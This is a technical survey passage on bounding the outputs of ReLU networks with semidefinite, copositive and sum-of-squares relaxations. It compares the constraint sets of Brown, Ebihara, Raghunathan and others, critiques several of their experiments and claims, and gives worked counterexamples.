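The S-procedure requires the remainder $q_0-\sum_i\tau_iq_i$ to be nonnegative at every vector. In a ReLU network, a neuron with input $z$ and output $y$ has both $y$ and $r=y-z$ nonnegative, and the distances of each network input from the ends of its interval are nonnegative too. These quantities determine the whole signal, so the remainder only needs to be nonnegative when all of them are. The method can then get arbitrarily close to the true maximum of any ReLU network on a box.

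For the single ReLU on $[-7,1]$, where the S-procedure proves only $y\le\tfrac43$, the exact bound follows from

$$1-y=y(x-y)+(1-y)^2+y(1-x).$$

The first term on the right is zero by the ReLU equation, and the other two are the remainder. At $(x,y)=(3,1)$ the remainder is −2, so this proof fails under the S-procedure. But the remainder is nonnegative whenever $y$ and $1-x$ are both nonnegative, as they are for every input in the interval.

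### Copositive and completely positive matrices

A symmetric matrix is copositive if its quadratic form is nonnegative on all vectors with nonnegative entries. Every positive semidefinite matrix is copositive, but the converse fails. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

has the form $2v_1v_2$, which is nonnegative if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are, but equals −2 at $(1,-1)$. With $s=1-x$, the remainder above is $(1-y)^2+ys$, and its matrix in the variables $(y,s,1)$ is copositive for the same reason.

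A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms $vv^\top$ where each $v$ has nonnegative entries. The cones of copositive and completely positive matrices are dual to each other. If $M$ is copositive and $X$ is completely positive, then $\langle M,X\rangle$ is a sum of values $v^\top Mv$ with $v\ge 0$, so it is nonnegative. Copositive matrices therefore appear in the dual problem, together with the multipliers, and completely positive matrices replace the positive semidefinite $X$ of the Shor relaxation.

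Testing whether a matrix is copositive is coNP-complete. To test for positive semidefiniteness, we only need the smallest eigenvalue. A search restricted to nonnegative vectors also has to settle which entries are zero, and there are $2^n$ possibilities. The connection with a known hard problem is short. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix of a graph, with a 1 for each pair of connected vertices, and let $E$ be the matrix of all ones. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the matrix

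$$\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)E-A$$

is copositive exactly when the graph has no group of more than $k$ vertices that are all connected to each other. Finding such groups is a standard NP-complete problem, so a fast test for copositivity would solve it.

Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, describe the usual substitute for a copositive matrix, which is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. Such a sum is always copositive, and a semidefinite program can search for one. Every copositive matrix with up to four rows has this form, but at every larger size some do not.

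A ring of five vertices gives the classic exception. It contains no three mutually connected vertices, so the matrix above is copositive for $k=2$. Doubling it gives

$$H=E-2A ,$$

a 5-by-5 matrix with −1 for each pair of neighbours on the ring and 1 everywhere else, including the diagonal.

Suppose $H=S+N$ with $S$ positive semidefinite and $N$ entrywise nonnegative. The form of $H$ is zero at $e_1+e_2$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The forms of $S$ and $N$ are both nonnegative there, so both are zero, which gives $Se_1=-Se_2$ and $N_{11}=0$. The same holds for every pair of neighbours. Going once around the ring changes the sign five times, so $Se_1=-Se_1=0$. Then $S_{11}+N_{11}=0$, which contradicts $H_{11}=1$.

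On the dual side, doubly nonnegative matrices, which are positive semidefinite and have nonnegative entries, replace completely positive ones. The 5-by-5 matrix with 1 on the diagonal, 0.618 between neighbours and 0 elsewhere is doubly nonnegative but not completely positive, because its inner product with $H$ is $5-6.18=-1.18$.

### Every quadratic constraint on a layer of ReLUs

We can now describe all the quadratic facts about a layer of $n$ ReLUs. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, consider quadratic forms in the layer's inputs $z$ and outputs $y$, with no constant term. Let $M$ be the matrix of such a form, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with entries ±1 that records which neurons are active. The form is nonnegative on every signal of the layer if and only if

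$$\begin{pmatrix}D\\\tfrac12(I+D)\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}M\begin{pmatrix}D\\\tfrac12(I+D)\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{is copositive for each of the }2^n\text{ choices of }D .$$

To prove this, we write $z=Da$, where $a_i=|z_i|$ and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the signs of $z$. Then $y=\tfrac12(I+D)a$, because the factor $\tfrac12(1+D_{ii})$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The value of the form is therefore $a^\top M_Da$, where $M_D$ is the matrix above. Conversely, every $D$ and every $a\ge 0$ give a pair $(z,y)$ that the layer can produce. A constraint with constant terms needs one extra row for the number 1, but the argument is otherwise the same.

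For one neuron the conditions are easy to solve. The form $\alpha z^2+2\beta zy+\gamma y^2$ is valid exactly when $\alpha\ge 0$, from inactive signals, and $\alpha+2\beta+\gamma\ge 0$, from active ones. It then equals

$$\alpha(y-z)^2+(\alpha+2\beta+\gamma)\,y^2+2(\alpha+\beta)\,y(z-y),$$

which is a multiple of the ReLU equation plus squares. Squares are nonnegative everywhere and never help the S-procedure, so a single neuron has no useful homogeneous constraint besides its equation. New constraints start with two neurons. One of them is $y_1y_2\ge 0$, whose matrix is not positive semidefinite for the pattern in which both neurons are active.

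Vahedi Noori and colleagues also state that only two functions satisfy the complete set of constraints, the ReLU and the flipped ReLU $-\max(0,-z)$. Quadratic forms cannot distinguish the two because they do not change when all signs are reversed. The statement is true if we also require continuity and at least two neurons. Without continuity, a function may behave like the ReLU at some inputs and like the flipped ReLU at others, because the constraints apply to each input separately.

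The MaxMin activation, which takes two numbers and returns the larger and the smaller, does not lead to copositivity. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that its complete set needs only two positive semidefinite conditions. MaxMin is linear on each of two half-planes. Reversing the sign of a vector outside a half-plane moves it inside and leaves the value of a quadratic form unchanged, so a quadratic form that is nonnegative on a half-plane is nonnegative everywhere. For two or more ReLUs, the linear regions are too narrow for this argument.

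The certificate of a whole network can be inexact even when the activations are described completely. The signals $(-3,0)$ and $(3,3)$ that keep the bound on $[-7,1]$ from being tight are both ReLU signals, so they satisfy every constraint in the complete set, and the bound stays at 4/3. The identity at the start of this section uses the product $y(1-x)$, which combines the neuron with the input interval.

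### Copositive multipliers

The complete set is also impractical, since it has as many conditions as brute force has linear programs. Ebihara and co-authors use a single copositive matrix instead. In their 2023 work on Lipschitz constants, Ebihara and colleagues start from the vector $(1,r,y)$, which has $2n+1$ nonnegative entries. For any copositive $Q$ and any numbers $\rho_i$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\r\\y\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}Q\begin{pmatrix}1\\r\\y\end{pmatrix}+\sum_i\rho_i\,y_ir_i\ \ge\ 0$$

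holds for every signal of the layer, because the first term is nonnegative and the second is zero. The S-procedure then searches over $Q$ and the $\rho_i$.

Copositivity is hard to test, so they search only over matrices $Q$ with nonnegative entries. The earlier work on recurrent networks by Ebihara and colleagues also allows $Q$ a positive semidefinite part, but this makes no difference to the certificate. The S-procedure subtracts the constraint from the claim and requires the remainder to be positive semidefinite. If a proof uses a positive semidefinite part in $Q$, dropping that part adds a positive semidefinite term to the remainder, so the proof still holds. The rest of $Q$ supplies a multiplier for each product of two entries of $(1,r,y)$.

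These products include everything that comes from comparing the slopes of neurons. The constraint of Fazlyab and colleagues for a pair of neurons is

$$(y_i-y_j)\big((z_i-z_j)-(y_i-y_j)\big)=y_ir_j+y_jr_i ,$$

where the equality uses $y_ir_i=y_jr_j=0$. Separate multipliers for $y_ir_j$ and $y_jr_i$ are at least as good as a common one for their sum. Ebihara and colleagues prove the same inclusion for the O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers, a standard family in control theory for functions with bounded slope.

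If copositivity could be tested exactly, this would give the same bounds as the complete set. The sum $\sum_iy_ir_i$ is zero on the signals of the layer and positive at all other nonnegative $(r,y)$. If a form is strictly positive on all nonzero signals, adding a large enough multiple of this sum makes it positive for all nonzero nonnegative $(r,y)$, so the form is copositive up to a multiple of the ReLU equations. A form that is only nonnegative on the signals becomes strictly positive after an arbitrarily small change.

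Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested both sets of multipliers on a feedback system with four ReLUs whose influence on the system grows with a factor $\alpha$. With the usual substitute for copositivity, they proved stability for $\alpha$ up to about 0.70 using the copositive multipliers and up to about 1.10 using the complete set. By the argument above, this difference comes from the substitute, which is exact for the complete set's sixteen 4-by-4 conditions but not for the copositive multipliers' single 8-by-8 condition. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead take such differences as a sign that the complete set is strictly larger.

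The tractable multipliers still improve on older ones. Ebihara and colleagues tested a recurrent network with six neurons while varying two of its weights. They added copositive multipliers to the best existing combination and proved stability for weights where that combination alone had failed. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) proved the stability of a system with five ReLUs for which the O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers were not enough.

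When no multipliers exist, the system may be unstable or the method may be too weak. Nishinaka and colleagues use the dual problem to distinguish these cases. If the dual matrix has rank one, it gives an initial state from which the system never settles, much as a rank-one solution gives a worst-case input for a feedforward network. In one example with two state variables, the state grows from that starting point by about 11% per unit of time.

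For slopes, Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive a complete set for the changes between two inputs, with $4^n$ copositivity conditions. It includes a valid constraint for pairs of neurons, which the pair version of LipSDP lacked:

$$(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)^2+2\,\Delta y_1\Delta y_2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

If $\Delta z_1$ and $\Delta z_2$ have the same sign, so do the output changes $\Delta y_1$ and $\Delta y_2$. If they have opposite signs, $\Delta y_1\Delta y_2$ is at least $\Delta z_1\Delta z_2$, and the left side is at least $\Delta z_1^2+\Delta z_2^2$. On a network with three ReLUs, this constraint did not improve the LipSDP bound of 1.2528. The complete set of constraints lowered the bound to 1.1817, which agrees to four decimal places with the steepest slope among ten million random pairs of inputs. Computing the bound with the complete set took 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for LipSDP.

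### An exact program for the whole network

Brown and colleagues treat the input set and all layers together. They split every neuron's input into a positive part $y_i$ and a negative part $r_i$, so that $z_i=y_i-r_i$, and they split the network's inputs in the same way. Each linear inequality on the inputs gets a slack variable, the nonnegative amount by which it holds. For $x\le 1$ the slack is $s=1-x$. The vector $\lambda$ lists all these parts and slacks. Verification then becomes a problem with only three ingredients:

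$$\lambda\ge 0,\qquad a_j^\top\lambda=b_j\ \text{ for all }j,\qquad y_ir_i=0\ \text{ for all }i .$$

The linear equations contain the weights and biases of every layer as well as the input constraints.

Let $\Lambda$ be the matrix that stands for the products of the entries of $\lambda$, and let $\Lambda[y_i,r_i]$ be its entry for $y_ir_i$. The exact program maximizes the output, a linear function of $\lambda$, subject to

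$$a_j^\top\lambda=b_j,\qquad \langle a_ja_j^\top,\Lambda\rangle=b_j^2,\qquad \Lambda[y_i,r_i]=0,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}\Lambda&\lambda\\\lambda^\top&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{completely positive.}$$

Each linear equation appears twice, once unchanged and once squared. Brown and colleagues call the squared version a self-quadratic constraint. If the input set is a bounded polytope, the program has the same optimal value as the original problem, and its optimal $\lambda$ is an average of optimal signals of the network.

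They obtain this from a general theorem of Burer's, but we can check it directly. By definition, the matrix is a sum of terms $u_ku_k^\top$ with nonnegative vectors $u_k$. Let $\xi_k$ be the last entry of $u_k$, and let $\lambda_k$ contain the others. If $\xi_k$ is positive, the term represents the signal $\lambda_k/\xi_k$ with weight $\xi_k^2$, and the weights add up to 1. Every signal satisfies the linear equations because each equation is paired with its square, as noted earlier. Since the slacks of each signal are nonnegative, its input lies in the input set. The products $y_ir_i$ are nonnegative for each signal and average to zero, so all of them are zero. The network therefore produces every signal in the sum, and the average output cannot exceed the largest output. A term with $\xi_k=0$ would be a direction in which some signal could move indefinitely, which is impossible when the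 input set is bounded.

All the constraints are equations, so their multipliers may have either sign. The remainder must be copositive instead of positive semidefinite. Because the input set is bounded, these bounds can be made arbitrarily close to the network's true maximum, although there may be no choice of multipliers that attains it.

The exact formulation does not make verification easier. The linear constraints describe the network exactly and are simple to handle, so all the difficulty of the original problem now lies in the requirement of complete positivity.

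To get a program that a computer can solve, Brown and colleagues replace complete positivity with double nonnegativity. The argument about the linear equations still works, because it needs only a positive semidefinite matrix. The next step fails because the signals we split the matrix into may now have negative entries. The nonnegative entries of $\Lambda$ ensure only that products of the signals' entries are nonnegative on average. One signal may have a negative slack and lie outside the input set while another makes up for it. The products $y_ir_i$ may also be positive for one signal and negative for another.

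The weaker condition is enough on $[-7,1]$. The signals $(-3,0)$ and $(3,3)$, with weights 5/9 and 4/9, give $y(1-x)$ an average of −8/3. This average is the entry of $\Lambda$ for $y$ and the slack $s$, and because it is negative, the relaxation rules out the solution. For harder problems we can tighten the relaxation. Brown and colleagues point to a hierarchy of cones due to Parrilo that starts with the doubly nonnegative matrices and shrinks toward the completely positive ones. Each level is a semidefinite program, but the programs quickly become too large for realistic networks.

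The bound from the doubly nonnegative relaxation is also exact if an optimal matrix is completely positive, whatever its rank. Brown and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden layers and computes $-|x_1|-|x_2|$ for inputs between −1 and 1. Its minimum is −2, at all four corners of the square, and their solver returned −2.0002. They factored the solution into four terms with nonnegative entries, one for each corner. The matrix had rank four, so the rank-one test would have been inconclusive, but the factorization proves that the bound is exact up to rounding.

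### What earlier certificates leave out

The exact program is a useful checklist for older methods. A network with 10 inputs in a box and 100 neurons has 220 nonnegative quantities: two distances for each input and the parts $y_i$ and $r_i$ of each neuron. These form 24,090 pairwise products, and the doubly nonnegative relaxation requires each product to be nonnegative on average.

| Product | Number | Earlier use |
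|---|---|---|
| Two distances of the same input | 10 | The usual interval constraints |
| $y_i$ and $r_i$ of the same neuron | 100 | The ReLU equations |
| $y_i$ and $r_j$ of different neurons | 9,900 | Fazlyab and colleagues, as 4,950 sums of two |
| $y_i$ and $y_j$, or $r_i$ and $r_j$ | 9,900 | Copositive multipliers |
| Distances of different inputs | 180 | Fazlyab and colleagues, for general polytopes |
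| A distance and a neuron's $y_i$ or $r_i$ | 4,000 | In none of these methods |

The last row contains the product that closes the gap on $[-7,1]$. Raghunathan and colleagues partly compensate with an interval constraint for each neuron's output.

Adding further products of the linear inequalities to the full relaxation does not tighten it. Brown and colleagues prove that if two inequalities both enter with slacks and paired equations, their product is the entry of $\Lambda$ for the two slacks, which is already nonnegative. Such products help only in weaker relaxations, where other methods add them as cuts.

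Brown and colleagues also list the self-quadratic constraints for the network's weights among those missing from both Raghunathan's and Fazlyab's methods. Their absence results from how Brown and colleagues rewrite these methods. The original versions use $Wx+b$ for the neuron's input instead of a separate variable, so every signal in the relaxation automatically satisfies the network's equations. The constraints go missing only if $r$ gets its own rows in the matrix and we impose $y-r=Wx+b$ just on average.

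This matters even for a single neuron with weight 1 and no bias. Let $x=0$, and let $(y,r)$ be $(2T,0)$ or $(0,2T)$ with equal probability. Both $y$ and $r$ average $T$, so $y-r$ equals $x$ on average, and $yr$ is always zero. The average output $T$ can therefore be arbitrarily large. The self-quadratic constraint excludes this case because $(y-r-x)^2$ averages $4T^2$ instead of 0. The rewritten version of Raghunathan's relaxation is therefore weaker than the original. The rewriting weakens Fazlyab's method in the same way but also strengthens it, because it replaces each sum $y_ir_j+y_jr_i$ with two separate constraints.

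### The experiment on small networks

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of each constraint on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output. The weights and biases were uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and both inputs ranged from −1 to 0.1. The task was to find a lower bound on the output. They used integer programming to compute each network's true minimum output.

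The full doubly nonnegative relaxation usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact. The researchers then removed one group of constraints at a time. Without the condition that $\Lambda$ has nonnegative entries, the relative errors ranged from 243 to $5.1\times10^4$. Without the self-quadratic constraints for the weights, they ranged from 63 to $4\times10^4$. Removing the linear input constraints loosened the bound the least and sometimes left it exact.

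The large errors show that the reduced relaxations are useless, but their exact size probably means little. As the paper defines them, neither program has a finite minimum if any output weight is negative. Without the self-quadratic constraints, the average output of the neuron with that weight can grow without limit, as in the example above. If entries can be negative, nothing bounds the average square of an input, so the relaxation can use inputs $T$ and $-T$ for any $T$, and the neuron's average output again has no limit. With 10 random output weights, the chance that none is negative is 1 in 1,024. The reported errors therefore presumably depend on where the solver stopped, unless the experiment included bounds that the paper does not mention.

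Of the earlier methods, Raghunathan's relaxation was never exact on these networks. Fazlyab's was sometimes exact, as was a version of Raghunathan's with additional linear cuts. All three had median errors orders of magnitude larger than the full relaxation's. The paper does not state whether the experiment used the original or the rewritten forms, so the comparison may be unfair, particularly to Raghunathan's method.

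The results of such a small test may not generalize to the hard instances of verification, which have many inputs. With two inputs, ten neurons divide the plane into at most 56 regions on which the network is affine, so at most 56 linear programs would solve each problem exactly. Unless P = NP, the doubly nonnegative relaxation must fail to give the exact answer for some networks, because it can be computed with a semidefinite program of moderate size.

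The later tests by Zhang and colleagues extend the result to wider and deeper networks, but these networks also had two inputs and random weights. Zhang and colleagues note that the relaxation is too large for interior-point methods at practical scale. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 500 undecided neurons, it would have 2,568 nonnegative quantities and about 3.3 million pairwise products.

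Ebihara and colleagues provide some evidence from a trained digit classifier. Their multipliers covered all products among the neurons' $y_i$ and $r_i$, and the bound was exact. But the inputs formed a ball, so the test did not involve products between neurons and input intervals.

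## Product constraints and cutting planes

A constraint that removes no signal can still improve the certified bound. Suppose $q\ge 0$ follows from constraints already in use. If the S-procedure can prove this, $q$ is a nonnegative combination of those constraints plus a function that is nonnegative everywhere, so adding $q\ge 0$ does not change the bound. If the S-procedure cannot prove it, $q$ and its multiplier add a term that the existing constraints cannot reproduce, and this can improve the bound.

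The easiest way to find such claims is to multiply two linear inequalities. For the ReLU on $[-7,1]$, where the S-procedure proved only 4/3, the inequalities $1-x\ge 0$ and $y\ge 0$ give $y(1-x)\ge 0$, the product in the exact proof from the previous section:

$$1-y=y(1-x)+y(x-y)+(1-y)^2 .$$

The proof does not use the constraint $(x+7)(1-x)\ge 0$, so the lower end of the interval does not matter. For any upper end $u>0$, the identity $u(u-y)=y(u-x)+y(x-y)+(u-y)^2$ proves $y\le u$.

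One product also proves the implication in the two-variable counterexample, where $x_1^2-x_2^2\ge 0$ and $x_1x_2\ge 0$ imply $x_2(x_1-x_2)\ge 0$ but no multipliers prove it. Reversing the signs of both variables changes none of these functions, so we may assume $x_1\ge 0$. The constraints then imply $x_2\ge 0$ and $x_1-x_2\ge 0$, and multiplying these two inequalities gives the claim.

The choice of factors matters. In Pólik and Terlaky's example, $u^2\ge 1$, $v^2\ge 1$, $u\ge 0$ and $v\ge 0$ imply $uv\ge 1$. Multiplying the two linear inequalities adds $uv\ge 0$, and the certified lower bound on $uv$ becomes 0. The sharper inequalities $u\ge 1$ and $v\ge 1$ are also true, and their product gives the exact bound:

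$$uv-1=(u-1)(v-1)+(u-1)+(v-1).$$

### Multiplying every pair

The reformulation-linearization technique of Sherali and Adams generalizes this. We list the linear inequalities known to hold, multiply every pair, and replace each product of variables with the corresponding entry of the relaxed matrix. From $n$ inequalities we get $n(n-1)/2$ products of different inequalities. The $n$ squares never help because they are nonnegative everywhere.

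The network with 10 inputs and 100 neurons has the 24,090 products counted in the previous section. Adding an upper bound on each neuron's output and one more linear inequality per neuron gives 420 inequalities and 87,990 products. The matrix still has 111 rows, but the solver must find a multiplier for every product.

Once all the products are present, the linear inequalities themselves become redundant. On $[-7,1]$, for example, the two distances $x+7$ and $1-x$ add up to 8, so any linear function $\ell$ satisfies

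$$\ell=\tfrac18\big[\ell\,(x+7)+\ell\,(1-x)\big].$$

Brown and colleagues found that products of inequalities are redundant if the doubly nonnegative relaxation already includes the inequalities' slack variables and squared equations.

### What products leave open

Products do not always close the gap. Take the two neurons that share their inputs,

$$y_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2),$$

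with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum of the outputs is at most 2, but neuron-wise constraints prove only $1+\sqrt2\approx 2.41$. Let $r_1=y_1-x_1-x_2$ and $r_2=y_2-x_1+x_2$. The four sides of the square and the conditions $y_i\ge 0$ and $r_i\ge 0$ make eight linear inequalities with 28 products. Two of these products lower the bound to $\sqrt{10}-1\approx 2.16$. With $w=\sqrt{2/5}$,

$$\begin{aligned}\sqrt{10}-1-y_1-y_2={}&r_1(1+x_2)+r_2(1-x_2)-\tfrac1w\,(y_1r_1+y_2r_2)\\&+\tfrac1{2w}\big[(1-x_1^2)+(1-w)^2(1-x_2^2)\big]\\&+\tfrac1{2w}\big[(y_1+y_2-x_1-2w)^2+(y_1-y_2-(1+w)x_2)^2\big].\end{aligned}$$

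The other 26 products do not help. Suppose the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have weight 0.474 each, and the inputs $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have weight 0.026 each. Let $y_1+y_2=x_1+1.265$ and $y_1-y_2=1.632\,x_2$. On average, and up to rounding, these signals satisfy both ReLU equations and all the product constraints, and their output is 2.16.

Two linear inequalities close the gap. Since $x_1\le 1$ and $1+x_2\ge 0$, the first output is at most $1+x_2$. Similarly, the second is at most $1-x_2$, so their sum is at most 2. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that holds for every real signal but fails for some solutions of the relaxation. These two cuts are not neuron-wise, because they contain $x_2$ separately from the neuron's total input. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many cuts of this kind, so in practice one solves the relaxation, adds cuts that its solution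 violates, and solves again.

### Activation bounds and pairwise constraints

Raghunathan and colleagues added an interval constraint for every neuron's output. For an undecided ReLU with input $z$ and largest possible output $u$, it is

$$y(u-y)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

This excludes solutions in which a neuron's average squared output is more than $u$ times its average output. It is also a product in disguise, since

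$$y(u-y)=y(u-z)+y(z-y)$$

and the last term is zero for a ReLU. If $u$ comes from interval arithmetic, $u-z$ is a weighted sum of the distances of the previous layer's values from the ends of their intervals. For $z=x_1+x_2$ on the square, for instance, $2-z=(1-x_1)+(1-x_2)$. The activation bound is thus an aggregate of the products of $y$ with those distances. Using the products separately is at least as strong, but it takes one constraint per connection instead of one per neuron.

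Even the aggregate reduced the share of images without a certificate from more than 90% to 18% on the adversarially trained digit classifier. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that intervals tighter than those from interval arithmetic could improve the certificates further.

The constraints of Fazlyab and colleagues for pairs of neurons are also sums of products, $y_ir_j+y_jr_i\ge 0$, with $r_i=y_i-z_i$. For two neurons with the same input, such a constraint becomes

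$$-(y_i-y_j)^2\ \ge\ 0,$$

which is why it forces identical neurons to have equal outputs. A network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs.

### The triangle cut

For a ReLU with inputs from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the triangle cut is the upper side of the triangle that linear programming methods use:

$$y\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Batten and co-authors (2021) added it to the semidefinite relaxation. According to Brown and colleagues, Batten's group did so because the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues was sometimes looser than the linear program.

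On $[-7,1]$ the cut is $y\le(x+7)/8$, which gives the exact bound 1. The solution that gives the bound 4/3 has an average input of −1/3, where the cut limits the average output to at most 5/6. Brown and colleagues observe that the cut can exclude averages of correct ReLU pairs, as it does here. It can also narrow the range of outputs for a given average input or force the average input into the interval. Sometimes it has no effect.

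For a single neuron, the cut has no effect if the interval is centred at zero. On $[-1,1]$, the relaxation already limits the average output to $\tfrac12(x+1)$ for an average input $x$, which is the same inequality as the cut. The cut does not help the two neurons with shared inputs either. At the solution with value 2.41, each neuron has an average input of 1 and an average output of 1.21, and the cut allows an average output of up to 1.5.

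Products can replace the triangle cut. On $[-7,1]$, it follows from $y(1-x)\ge 0$ and the usual constraints:

$$x+7-8y=\tfrac18(x+7)(1-x)+6\,y(1-x)+8\,y(x-y)+\tfrac18(x+7-8y)^2 .$$

On other intervals, the two products $y(u-z)$ and $(y-z)(z-l)$ are always enough. The cut is still attractive because it needs only one linear inequality per neuron.

On its own, without the quadratic constraints, the triangle is much weaker. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two relaxations on three digit classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 and 1,000 test images for each network. The entries are the percentages of images that each method failed to certify:

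| Training method | Linear program with triangles | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a bound for the gradient | 97% | 20% |
| Training against the linear program | 22% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 18% |

The linear program is exact when no neuron switches between active and inactive. For a typical image, 20% of the hidden neurons switched in the network trained against the linear program, compared with 75% in the network with the gradient penalty. The linear program's low failure rate in the second row therefore depends on training that suits the method.

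### Layers, selected products and branching

Batten and co-authors also made the problem smaller. The usual constraints never multiply variables from non-adjacent layers, so most entries of the large matrix appear in none of them. The layer-based relaxation replaces this matrix with one smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers and requires the small matrices to agree where they overlap. For a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, one matrix with 1,585 rows becomes one with 885 rows and seven with 201. The smaller program is equally tight, because a standard completion theorem lets us fill in the missing entries and keep the large matrix positive semidefinite. However, it cannot include constraints on products of variables from non-adjacent layers.

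Lan and co-authors (2022) applied the reformulation-linearization technique to the layer-based relaxation. They multiplied triangle cuts and interval bounds with each other and used a heuristic to select some of the products. Their method can recover the product that closes the gap on $[-7,1]$, because multiplying the triangle cut by $y$ gives

$$y(x+7-8y)=7\,y(1-x)+8\,y(x-y).$$

Ma and Sojoudi (2020) offer another approach, non-convex cuts. In a rank-one matrix, $X_{xx}=X_x^2$, but positive semidefiniteness gives only $X_{xx}\ge X_x^2$. The reverse inequality is not convex, so a semidefinite program cannot include it directly, but such a condition can be used by dividing the interval into pieces. On a piece from $a$ to $b$, every signal satisfies $x^2\le(a+b)x-ab$, so a real input satisfies this inequality for at least one piece. For $[-7,1]$ divided at 0, the matrix behind the bound 4/3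 has $X_{xx}=9$ and $X_x=-\tfrac13$. It violates the inequality for both pieces, since the left piece requires $X_{xx}\le\tfrac73$ and the right piece requires $X_{xx}\le-\tfrac13$.

Branch-and-bound makes this division explicit by solving one problem with a neuron active and another with it inactive. It keeps the worse bound and repeats the split for other neurons where necessary. Lan and co-authors (2023) combined branch-and-bound with semidefinite relaxations. With enough branching the bound becomes exact, but the number of problems can grow exponentially.

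### Products of higher degree

We can also multiply more than two factors. In a sum-of-squares certificate, the multipliers are polynomials instead of numbers:

$$q_0=\sigma_0+\sum_i\sigma_i\,q_i+\sum_j\rho_j\,h_j .$$

Here each $\sigma_i$ is a sum of squares of polynomials, the equations are $h_j=0$, and each $\rho_j$ can be any polynomial. The certificate has order $\omega$ if every term has degree at most $2\omega$. When the constraints are quadratic, the order-one certificate is the S-procedure. A term such as $y^2(1-x)$ is a product of three factors.

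At order two, the ReLU on $[-7,1]$ needs no separate product constraint:

$$1-y=(1-y)^2+(1-y)^2\,y+y^2(1-x)+y\cdot y(x-y).$$

The multiplier of $y\ge 0$ is $(1-y)^2$, the multiplier of $1-x\ge 0$ is $y^2$, and the multiplier of the ReLU equation is $y$.

If the inputs lie in a box, the bounds converge to the true maximum as the order grows, but order $\omega$ requires a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree up to $\omega$. For 110 variables, the number of rows rises from 111 at order one to 6,216 at order two. Researchers therefore look for networks in which order two is enough and the problem splits into small blocks.

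*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, from July 2026, gives such conditions for networks with one hidden layer and inputs in a box. Each undecided neuron may share inputs with at most one other. If two neurons do share inputs, the theorem has three further hypotheses:

- Both neurons depend on the shared inputs through the same linear combination $t$.
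- For every value of $t$, each neuron's private inputs can still make its total input positive or negative.
- Any direct dependence of the output on the inputs, through neurons that are always active, uses only $t$ and the combinations of private inputs that feed the two neurons.

The abstract leaves out the last condition, but the theorem requires it.

The proof starts by finding the convex hull of the signals a pair of neurons can produce. Both neurons depend linearly on $t$ before the ReLU, so the hull is determined by the two extreme values of $t$, where each neuron contributes an ordinary triangle. By Farkas' lemma, the claim is then a weighted sum of single-neuron inequalities, which an earlier result certifies.

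The worked example has four inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

$$\max(0,\tfrac12x_1+x_2)+2\max(0,-\tfrac12x_1+x_3)-\max(0,x_4)+\max(0,x_2+2).$$

The maximum output is 6.5. A solver found an order-two certificate for the pair of neurons that share $x_1$, with coefficient errors of at most $1.5\cdot10^{-8}$. Simple cuts prove the same bound. The first two ReLUs are at most $1+\tfrac12x_1$ and $1-\tfrac12x_1$, and the last is at most 3, so the output is at most $6-\tfrac12x_1\le 6.5$.

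The earlier result about single neurons, that every true linear inequality about one ReLU over a box has an order-two certificate, appears to be too strong. A counterexample is the cut $1+x_2-y\ge 0$ for $y=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$ and $y=\varepsilon$, for a small positive $\varepsilon$, the left side of the cut equals $-\varepsilon$. All the linear inequalities hold at this point, so their terms in any certificate are nonnegative. Only the ReLU equation fails, by $\varepsilon^2$, and its term is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$ in size. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the terms cannot sum to $-\varepsilon$, so no certificate of any degree exists.

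The network $\max(0,x_1+x_2)-\max(0,1+x_2)$ is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. It never exceeds 0 on the square. Its second neuron is always active, so only one neuron is undecided and the hypotheses about pairs do not apply. Yet no certificate of any degree proves the bound 0. Some certificate attains the best bound of each order here, so the order-two bound is strictly above 0. This failure comes from a neuron whose input is exactly zero at a corner of the square, so ruling out such neurons would remove the counterexample.

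The same argument applies to the two neurons with shared inputs. No sum-of-squares certificate built from their original constraints proves a bound of exactly 2, whatever the degree of the products. Higher orders can only approach this bound, which the two linear cuts give immediately.

### Solving time and the number of classes

Even without most of these additions, semidefinite certification is slow. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image on a four-core computer, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. Certifying a classifier also requires a separate semidefinite program for every wrong class.

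Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, replace these programs with a single one. They introduce a variable $\beta_j$ for each wrong class, which is 1 for the highest-scoring wrong class and 0 for the others. The program minimizes the right class's score minus $\sum_j\beta_js_j$, where $s_j$ is the score of class $j$. If the minimum is nonnegative, no wrong class can score higher than the right one.

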